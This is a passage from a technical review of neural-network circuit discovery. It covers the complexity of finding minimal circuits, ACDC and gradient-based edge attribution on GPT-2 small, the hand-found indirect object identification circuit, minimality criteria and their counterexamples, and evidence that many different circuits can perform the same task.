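|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | 2 − φ(x) | 1 on every input |
| One of them | 1 − φ(x) | 0 where φ is true, 1 elsewhere |
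| Neither | −φ(x) | 0 on every input |

If φ is true on some input, one neuron is not enough, and the only quasi-minimal circuit is {*p*, *q*}. If φ is never true, either neuron is enough, so {*p*, *q*} has no breaking point and the quasi-minimal circuits are {*p*} and {*q*}. We can therefore tell whether φ can be true by counting the neurons in the circuit the search returns, so a polynomial-time search would imply P = NP.

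This does not settle the version that Adolfi and colleagues define, in which the hidden neurons that compute φ are removable too. A search could remove the neuron that carries the value of φ and return *p* as the breaking point of what remains, which is correct whether or not φ can be true. A gadget that forces every faithful circuit to keep φ, as in the Σ₂ᵖ proof, does not help, because a neuron that every faithful circuit must keep is a breaking point of the whole network. A search could then return the whole network and name that neuron. A hardness proof would have to use networks that have no such easy answers, and a fast algorithm would have to find one in every network.

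Checking a single deletion on all inputs is also hard in a related setting. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies removing inputs, such as sensors or form fields, from a system without changing its decisions. Checking whether one input can be removed is coNP-complete when a compact circuit describes the system and every combination of binary inputs can occur, even if the system chooses between only two actions.

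Simas also compares a finite test set with full coverage, using a classifier of handwritten digits that reads each image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Keeping 11 blocks preserves every prediction on 510 held-out images, but preserving every prediction on all 4¹⁶ combinations (about 4.3 billion) takes 15 blocks. The classifier is a decision tree, so one can check the global result by comparing its leaves instead of running every combination. The example involves input blocks, not neurons, but it suggests that a global test can be feasible when a checker can exploit the model's structure.

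### Exact and relaxed queries

In this table, n is the number of removable neurons, and all relaxed versions use a fixed list of inputs.

| Query | Exact version | Relaxed version | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u neurons: NP-complete locally, Σ₂ᵖ-complete globally | One known breaking point: log₂ n tests. All breaking points: at most n(n + 1)/2 tests | Any guarantee about size; a smaller faithful circuit may remain inside |
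| Patching | At most k neurons: NP-complete locally | One known breaking point: log₂ n tests, if the unpatched output differs from the target | Any guarantee about size; the other patches may be superfluous |
| Ablation and clamping | At most u neurons: NP-complete locally | One neuron known to matter: log₂ n tests, given a starting set that changes the output | Any guarantee about size; the intervention may affect most of the network |
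| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons: NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Check of a given set: one test, if faithfulness is monotone | The search for a small set, and the guarantee when faithfulness is not monotone |
| Robustness | Any k neurons of H: coNP-complete | Small H: at most 2^\|H\| tests | Information about neurons outside H |
| Gnostic neurons | Polynomial time on given inputs | None needed | Nothing, though selectivity does not show an effect on the output |
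| Global quasi-minimal circuit | Open; log₂ n tests, each covering every input | The same search on the listed inputs | Faithfulness on all other inputs |

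## Automated circuit discovery in transformers

Adolfi and colleagues apply their theory by name to one practical method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) to speed up work that researchers had been doing by hand. Researchers would choose a behaviour and some prompts that elicit it, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch one part after another to see which parts mattered. ACDC automates the patching. Faster methods have since largely replaced it, but it is still a good test of whether quasi-minimality describes what practical searches find.

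### One test per edge

The components in ACDC are edges. Every attention head and multilayer perceptron in a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later parts take as input, so the graph has an edge from each part to every later part. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads.

ACDC removes an edge by patching it with the value it would carry on a corrupted prompt. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model reads a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave the milk to" and should continue with "John". The corrupted prompt has the same form but three unrelated names, so a patched edge carries no information about who should get the milk.

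ACDC measures the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the full model G and those of the circuit H:

D(G‖H) = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that G and H give to the next token t. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical, and ACDC averages it over the prompts. The search then makes one pass:

1. Start with H as the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
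2. Visit the nodes in reverse order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge e entering the node, compute D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H).
4. If this increase is less than τ, remove e for good. Otherwise keep it.

Each edge gets one test, so a pass over GPT-2 small takes about 33,000 tests. One IOI run on a coarser graph took eight minutes on a single GPU, while runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

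### Comparison with circuits found by hand

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, about 0.2 percent of the graph. All 68 belong to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they include all five of its component types. But ACDC recovered only about a quarter of that circuit, which has 262 edges in the version Conmy and colleagues used.

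On IOI, ACDC returned a circuit with nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 in the circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand. It missed the "negative" heads, which reduce the model's score for the correct answer. Lowering τ from 0.0575 to 0.00398 added those heads, but the circuit then had 443 edges and included heads that the earlier researchers had not documented.

A mismatch doesn't show which circuit is wrong. Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits probably contain extraneous edges and lack some important ones. To compare methods over many thresholds, they used the area under a curve that plots correctly recovered edges against wrongly included ones. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5. ACDC's scores depend heavily on how it measures damage and what it patches in:

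| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own metric, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, ACDC beat both rival methods on all three tasks. The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit, however, came from a run with the task's own metric, where ACDC scored only 0.46. A score below 0.5 need not mean worse than guessing, because the calculation assumes the worst case between tested thresholds. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly only when it patched with zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts.

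### Is ACDC a quasi-minimal search?

Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard, such as finding a minimal sufficient circuit. They consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits instead. In their view, this explains why such methods return superfluous parts, why the circuits can be unfaithful beyond the test data, and why results vary so much with tasks and settings.

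Theorems support the negative claim, but they don't cover ACDC exactly. They concern single neurons in multilayer perceptrons, whereas ACDC removes edges between much larger parts of a transformer. For subset-minimal circuits, they also assume a size limit that ACDC doesn't have, and how hard the problem is without that limit remains open. For minimum circuits, the ten-neuron clique network is a counterexample, since a greedy pass often misses its smallest circuit.

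The positive claim is a conjecture. Adolfi and colleagues give no proof for ACDC like the one for binary search, and they do not measure how many breaking points ACDC's circuits have.

ACDC can return a circuit with no breaking point. If the damage is 0 when the output is right and 1 when it is wrong, and τ is ½, ACDC returns such a circuit on the earlier three-neuron network, where a single greedy pass also did.

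### A threshold on each step

That example behaves like a fixed faithfulness test only because the damage is always 0 or 1. With a graded measure, ACDC's rule limits the *increase* in divergence at each removal but not the total. Hadad and colleagues cite the ACDC paper when they give a ceiling on KL divergence as an example of a faithfulness test. However, their proof that a greedy pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit needs such a ceiling, so it does not apply to ACDC as published.

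Suppose 100 edges each add 0.05 to the divergence when removed, and τ is 0.0575. ACDC removes all of them and ends with a divergence of 5. A greedy pass with a fixed ceiling of 0.5 would remove ten and keep 90, each of which is a breaking point. ACDC can also make the opposite error, because it keeps an edge that adds 0.06 even if the circuit's divergence is still far below any ceiling a researcher would set.

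The only general guarantee is that the final divergence is less than τ times the number of removed edges. For a docstring run that removed 1,343 edges with τ = 0.095, that limit is about 128, which rules out nothing of interest. The measured values are much lower, but still many times larger than τ:

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Average lead of the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
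| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, task's own metric, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The last column compares logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one found by hand, but on average both give a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. At a divergence of 1.2, the circuit gives the model's likely tokens, on a geometric average, only about 30 percent of the probability that the model gives them. Such a circuit is quasi-minimal only under a loose standard of faithfulness.

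An ACDC run can still incidentally identify some breaking points. The circuit doesn't change after the last removal, so any edge that ACDC tests and keeps after that has been tested in the final circuit, and removing it raises the divergence by at least τ. If the ceiling is the final circuit's own divergence, every such edge is a breaking point. But if ACDC removes the last edge it visits, there are no such edges, and this will often happen when it removes more than 99 percent of all edges. Retesting every edge in the finished circuit would show which ones are breaking points. For the Greater-Than circuit, this would add 68 tests to the about 33,000 already run during the search.

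### Three complaints about the results

Quasi-minimality plausibly explains why circuits contain superfluous parts, but it understates how thoroughly ACDC tests its circuits. A binary search may never test most of the components it returns, while ACDC tests every edge once. An edge in ACDC's final circuit is superfluous only if later removals made it so, or if the researcher's standard of faithfulness is looser than ACDC's threshold.

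Circuits are unfaithful beyond the test data for a simpler reason, which is that the data is narrow. The IOI experiments used 50 prompts built from one template, and a minimum circuit for those prompts could fail on others just as easily. No hardness result supports computational complexity as the explanation either, since Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of finding global quasi-minimal circuits as an open problem.

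Even a perfect search would return different circuits when the metric or the patching values change, as in the XOR network. The order of the search also matters. Conmy and colleagues built a transformer that outputs 1 if either of its two attention heads does. ACDC removes whichever head's edge it visits first and keeps the other. They count this as a failure because the true mechanism uses both heads, but it is a success by the standard of minimality because one head is enough. A better search would not resolve this conflict, since finding a small sufficient circuit and giving a complete account of the mechanism are different goals in this case.

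### Ranking edges with gradients

Testing tens of thousands of edges is slow, so later methods estimate the effect of each one from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all edges after a few runs of the model. A variant, EAP-IG, makes the estimates more accurate by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and the original input. The researcher then chooses how many of the top-scoring edges to keep.

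Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared such methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their measure of faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference in logits between two competing answers, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything patched. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full network 1. Instead of judging one circuit, they build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and calculate the area between f and 1. A smaller area means that the circuits stay closer to the model across sizes.

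EAP-IG did best overall, though the main comparison has no entry for ACDC. Patching every edge individually to measure its exact effect was not always the best method. On IOI, exact patching scored 0.02 (lower is better) for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters. For the same Qwen model, EAP-IG scored 0.02 and random scores gave 0.72. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

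None of these scores shows that a circuit contains an edge whose removal would break it, because the benchmark never removes an edge from a finished circuit to check whether f drops below a fixed limit. This test would be easy to add. Circuits made of the top-scoring edges form a nested sequence, from the full network to the empty circuit. If "faithful" means f ≥ 0.9, the full network is faithful and the empty circuit is not, which is all the binary search needs. In a graph of 32,923 edges, 16 tests would find a faithful circuit and an edge whose removal makes it unfaithful, so the circuit would be quasi-minimal.

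In a later competition on the same benchmark, entries that combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

### Training networks with few connections

Another way to get smaller circuits is to change the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set most weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

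They then isolated circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A training procedure selected which nodes to keep, rewarding both low error and small size. They fixed deleted nodes at their average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with similar prediction error on the training text. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is as small as one neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight.

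Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit from its network and found that performance on the task dropped sharply. This is evidence that the full network needs the circuit as a whole, which isn't true of many sufficient circuits, but it doesn't show that any individual node is a breaking point. They acknowledge that the pruning leaves a few nodes with negligible effect, and they removed such nodes by hand from the circuits they studied closely.

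Those circuits were useful without a proof of minimality. One of them tracks how deeply Python lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. I think correct predictions like this are better evidence of understanding than a small edge count.

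A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, which is not true of the dense models it tested.

However, weight-sparse transformers are new networks, so a circuit found in one explains that transformer rather than an existing model. Gao and colleagues consider such transformers too inefficient to ever match the abilities of leading models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with learned mappings between the activations of the two, but they describe the results as preliminary.

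### Retraining a network to shrink its circuits

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model and retrains it so that one chosen behaviour fits into fewer edges. The original weights stay frozen, and all changes go into an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked 30 percent.
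3. Train the adapter so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's predictions.
4. Accept the round if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points of the full graph's and a measure of general language ability worsens by at most 5 percent. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

Unlike ACDC, this procedure checks every round against fixed limits, so small losses cannot build up unnoticed.

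Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, the condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. They were about 18 times smaller for IOI and for continuing repeated sequences, but only 2.7 times smaller for docstrings.

Some of the circuits are small enough to test every subset of their edges. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits with at most 13 edges each. In 11 of them, no proper subset was faithful, so they are subset-minimal on the examples tested and every edge is a breaking point. The other eight contained superfluous edges. In the worst case, 3 of a circuit's 12 edges were faithful on their own. The corresponding circuits from the unmodified models were too large to check this way, since even the smallest had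 68 edges and therefore 2⁶⁸ subsets.

For larger circuits, he removed single edges and counted those whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. Depending on the behaviour, the median share of such edges was between 2.5 and 15 percent in the condensed circuits and 0 percent in the unmodified models' circuits. The unmodified models' circuits may still have breaking points. For example, if a circuit is already 4 points below the full graph, an edge whose removal lowers accuracy by another 2 points is a breaking point under the 5-point limit, but he would not have counted it.

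Most of the reduction comes from changing the network. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without training the adapter, the circuits were larger in 29 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. The 316-fold reduction is therefore not evidence that the original model contained a circuit that small.

The retrained models stay close to the originals. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 percent of test examples, and EAP-IG had ranked nearly all their edges highly before retraining. But models can give the same outputs through different mechanisms. In one IOI experiment, Senthil Kumar altered the internal signal that, according to the published account of GPT-2 small, identifies the name to avoid. The answer changed as predicted in 93 percent of cases for the condensed circuit and 64.5 percent for the unmodified model, so the published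 account fits the retrained circuit better than it fits the unmodified model.

Backup components may explain some of that difference. The hand-found IOI circuit includes eight heads that mostly take over when the main ones fail, and condensation dropped three of them. Switching off the behaviour in the original GPT-2 small would still require disabling those three.

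## Are published transformer circuits minimal?

The hand-found circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small contains attention heads that can be removed without making it less faithful, and measurements in the original paper are enough to show this. Search methods are usually judged against this circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit, calls IOI the most replicated task in circuit discovery and uses the circuit's heads to check six search algorithms. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls the circuit the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model.

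### The 26 heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated indirect object identification (IOI) sentences from 15 templates. The right continuation is always the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high.

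The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that a name has appeared before |
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about a name to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by a second route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
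| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. They never removed the multilayer perceptrons. When they removed all the attention heads outside the circuit, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

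Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, they removed all three, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had taken over. They selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of these closely resemble name movers, and the other four behave in various ways. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

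### Mattering in some context

A search for breaking points would tend to discard backup heads, because they do little while the name movers work. Wang and colleagues wanted an explanation that includes them. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs, and let M be the full model. Their three criteria are:

- faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small;
- completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small;
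- minimality: for every head v in C, there is a subset K of the *other* heads such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after losing the same heads. To test for minimality, a researcher can first remove some set K from the circuit and then check whether a component v matters in what is left. A breaking point must matter even when K is empty, with the rest of the circuit in place.

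The two-neuron network from earlier shows the difference. On the input where either *a* or *b* alone is enough, the network has no breaking point, but each neuron matters once the other is removed, so the pair is minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense.

A head fails the minimality criterion only if it has no sizeable effect alongside any subset of the other heads. In a circuit of 26 heads, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, such subsets for each head. Finding one that gives a sizeable effect is enough to show that a head passes, but showing that it fails could require testing them all. All 26 heads passed, but the criterion accepted small effects. The two weakest heads changed the logit difference by 0.04, about 1 percent of the original.

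The paper's appendix lists the K used for each head, and only one head, 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), was tested with K empty. However, some of the other sets K contain a single head, so the same list also gives the effect of removing each of those heads alone:

| Head removed | Class | Logit difference | Distance from the full model's 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.62 | 0.94 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.26 | 1.30 |
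| 2.2 | Previous token | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 3.27 | 0.29 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | 3.13 | 0.43 |

If "faithful" means within 1.0 of the full model, then heads 9.9, 2.2 and 4.11 are breaking points and the circuit is quasi-minimal. But the circuit is not locally minimal at any tolerance that it meets, because removing either negative head brings it closer to the full model. The 2.62 in the first row is lower than the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness result, but the negative heads are superfluous with either figure. These results are for the average logit difference, and a test that compares the whole distribution of predictions might find the negative heads necessary.

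The circuit is also not subset-minimal. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads, two induction heads instead of four, and two duplicate token heads instead of three. All 13 of its heads are in the larger circuit, and its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's. They preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one is less complete. When the same class of heads is removed from the 13-head circuit and the full model, the model does much better. But when they searched greedily for the most damaging K, both circuits did badly. For the 26-head circuit, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, so it also leaves out much of what the model can use when heads are removed.

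The patching values also affect which heads seem to matter. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, induction head 5.5 ranks second among all heads when the replacement activations come from sentences with three unrelated names. Another common method exchanges names for similar ones. With that method, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by individual effect. Their contribution comes almost entirely from interactions with other components.

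### Counterexamples to the criteria

A circuit can satisfy all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria and contain a smaller circuit that also satisfies them. Niels and Iván showed this in a blog post, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, written during a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24.

In their example, a node A performs a task perfectly. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the output node adds up all three. The constants cancel when both are present, but either one alone ruins the answer. Removal means zeroing, and the score F is 1 for perfect performance and 0 for failure:

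| Circuit | F |
|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 (the full model) | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| Any circuit without A | 0 |

The full model is faithful and complete because it is compared with itself. It is minimal because removing any one node lowers F from 1 to 0, even with K empty. The circuit {A} is also faithful. It is complete because there are only two sets to check: removing nothing leaves both scores at 1, and removing A leaves both at 0. It is minimal because A is essential. Both circuits therefore meet the criteria, although two thirds of the larger one is unnecessary.

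All three nodes of the larger circuit are breaking points, so local minimality fails as it did for the cancelling pairs in the XOR network. Wang and colleagues' choice of K does not cause this failure. Niels and Iván recommend scoring every subset of nodes instead of every node, which means scoring 67 million subsets for 26 heads.

The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If a single node replaces the −1 and +1 nodes, it always outputs 0 and never affects the score, so the full model is no longer minimal. Splitting that node in two makes the full model minimal again, even though the computation is the same.

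Another problem is specific to Wang and colleagues' criterion, which counts a change in F in either direction. The circuit {A, −1} fails at the task completely, but it counts as minimal because removing −1 raises F from 0 to 1. The published evidence that the IOI circuit needs 9.6, one of its three main name movers, has the same problem. Once K = {9.9, 10.0} has been removed, also removing 9.6 slightly improves performance, raising the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

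Niels and Iván also model backup heads. Node A does half of a task, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other half, though B₁ suppresses B₂ when both are present. The full model, {A, B₁} and {A, B₂} each score 1, while A alone scores 0.5. In the full model, only A is a breaking point. Removing either B₁ or B₂ gives a locally minimal circuit, but that circuit is incomplete, because removing its remaining B node halves its score, while removing the same node from the full model leaves the score at 1. No faithful circuit in this network is both complete and locally minimal.

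### A statistical test for unnecessary edges

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested edges instead of heads, always with the rest of the circuit in place. For an edge e in a circuit C, they measured

δ(e, C) = the average over inputs x of |s(C(x)) − s(C₋ₑ(x))|,

where s is the task's score and C₋ₑ is the circuit without e. A small δ suggests that the circuit doesn't need the edge. To decide what counts as small, they added a random path from input to output to the circuit, removed one of its new edges and recorded the effect. They assumed that such paths are useless, so many repetitions show what removing a useless edge typically does.

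The null hypothesis is that e has a larger effect than a random added edge with a probability above 90 percent. The test statistic is the share of sampled random edges that have a smaller effect than e. If this share is significantly below 90 percent, the test rejects the null hypothesis and classes e as unnecessary. The whole circuit fails if any tested edge is unnecessary. The significance level is 5 percent, divided by the number of edges tested to limit false positives.

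Shi and colleagues ran this and two other strict tests on six circuits. *Equivalence* requires that the circuit and the model be about equally likely to score higher on a random input. *Independence* requires that the scores of the model without the circuit be unrelated to those of the full model.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
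| Computing the proportion of a token | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Small trained transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small trained transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The caption of the original table describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the paper's text treats it as a pass. The two synthetic circuits, whose mechanisms were known in advance, passed every test. None of the four circuits that researchers discovered in trained models passed them all, and the two from GPT-2 small failed every one.

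Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness, starting with the edges that had the least effect. This makes ACDC's result on Greater-Than look better, since the three quarters of the hand-found circuit that ACDC missed probably included many unnecessary edges. Faithfulness is not monotone in the IOI circuit, where it went up and down as more edges were removed. Shi and colleagues mention the negative heads as an example of this complexity.

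The test of individual edges was stricter for the two circuits that failed, IOI and Greater-Than, because Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 random edges for those circuits and 1,000 for the others. Suppose an edge has a larger effect than 88 percent of random edges. With 10,000 random edges, 88 percent is 6.7 standard deviations below 90 percent, so the edge counts as unnecessary. With 1,000, it is only 2.1 standard deviations below, which is too little to count the edge as unnecessary after correcting for the docstring circuit's 37 edges. This difference doesn't account for the failures, since so many edges turned out to be removable.

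A circuit can also pass the test without needing every edge. In the docstring model, the random edges had almost no effect, so an edge of the circuit needed only a slight effect to pass. Shi and colleagues could still remove a few edges from that circuit without harm.

These results date from 2024 and concern small models. In 2026, Senthil Kumar added pairwise edge removal to the subset tests on his retrained models, which revealed dependencies that single removals miss. For IOI, he also found that a gradient-based search in the unmodified model needed 61 heads to match the accuracy of the condensed circuit, and 36 of those heads have no role in the published account.

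### How many circuits fit

If a network is small enough, researchers can count all the circuits that perform its task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 with perfect accuracy.

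Next they interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

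The count of 85 overstates the number of rival mechanisms because Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal. Adding one idle neuron to a perfect circuit produces a circuit that also counts as perfect. In the six-node XOR network from earlier, 16 circuits are faithful but only 5 are subset-minimal. Requiring minimality would shorten the list, but probably not to one circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that they could not use sparsity to single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

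Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for more than one IOI circuit. After finding the first, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time when all other edges were set to zero. They share 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

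Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backup heads, which take over after damage. They believe the rival circuits coexist in normal operation, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Setting 96 percent of a model's edges to zero is itself severe damage, so a circuit that survives it *can* do the task, but the intact model may not be using it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews better evidence of parallel operation from work on Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

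The two circuits are also less independent than their small overlap suggests. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about the same as guessing between two names. Yet the remaining network had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the second circuit relies on some of the 96 shared edges, or the thousands of extra edges interfere with it, in which case faithfulness is not monotone.

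### A breaking point in one circuit among many

Chen and colleagues then found an IOI circuit with only three edges, and report that none of them is indispensable, meaning that the search still finds another good circuit when any one of the three is excluded. This is a claim about the model. Removing any one edge could still break the three-edge circuit, but that would not show what the model needs. The route from a duplicate token head through an S-inhibition head to a name mover takes at least four edges from input to output, so the small circuit must do the task differently from the published one. It may also be so small because the test is easy, since accuracy depends only on which of two names gets the higher score.

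If a model has ten faithful circuits that share no components, disabling all of them requires removing at least ten components. Removing a breaking point of one circuit leaves the other nine intact.

One response is to look for components that recur across many searches. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) does this for attention heads in the language model Gemma-9B, on judging grammar and checking sums and simple word problems. It defines a minimum sufficient head circuit as the smallest set of heads H such that restoring *any* K heads of H, while the rest of H stays removed, brings performance above a threshold. If K = 10 and the set has eleven heads, removing any one leaves ten, which are enough by definition, so the set has no breaking point. As written, the definition is also too weak. Any set of ten heads satisfies it, because restoring all ten restores the full model.

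The search is more selective. It starts with the heads in the layers whose removal does the most harm, restores random groups of them, and discards the groups that help least. Chowdhary and colleagues ran it 20 times per task. A few "super-heads" appeared in nearly every run for grammar and sums, but none stood out for word problems. Other heads varied from run to run, which they take as a sign that several equivalent circuits exist. Chance could also produce this variation, because the search sampled only ten groups at each step. The threshold was also low. For checking sums, a circuit had to recover only a quarter of the lost performance, which meant an accuracy of about 66 percent, compared with 99 percent for the full model.

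A component that recurs in every circuit may still reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models and found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, were consistent across examples of a task. But removing one task's circuit harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

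The first multilayer perceptron in GPT-2 small is an extreme case of an essential but uninformative part. Removing it makes the model rank the wrong name above the correct one on IOI. If perceptrons counted as removable components, the entire model would be a quasi-minimal circuit for IOI, with that perceptron as its breaking point.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues argue that circuits can still be useful from a pragmatic standpoint, where an explanation may only have to predict what a network will do or help someone control it. Several explanations can meet that standard, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions. For people who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that also require a circuit to account for the components it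 leaves out.

The pragmatic case is stronger for prediction than for control. Two circuits that produce the same output for every input are equally useful for predicting the model's output, but they can imply different effects from removing an attention head. Only an experiment on the full model can determine the actual effect.

Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of the first kind. In their account, the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" where Mary was the right answer, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. The prediction also doesn't depend on the backup or negative heads, and the 13-head circuit would have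 led to the same experiment.

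## Circuits certified by verification in vision networks

A circuit that passes faithfulness tests on a set of inputs may still fail on an input slightly different from one of them. Hadad and colleagues replace such tests with proofs that cover every input in a continuous region. They work with small image networks, where a region is easy to define as all images close to a given one.

### Varying the input and the patching values

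Let B(x, ε) be the set of images in which no pixel differs from image x by more than ε. A circuit C of a network G is *input-robust* around x if

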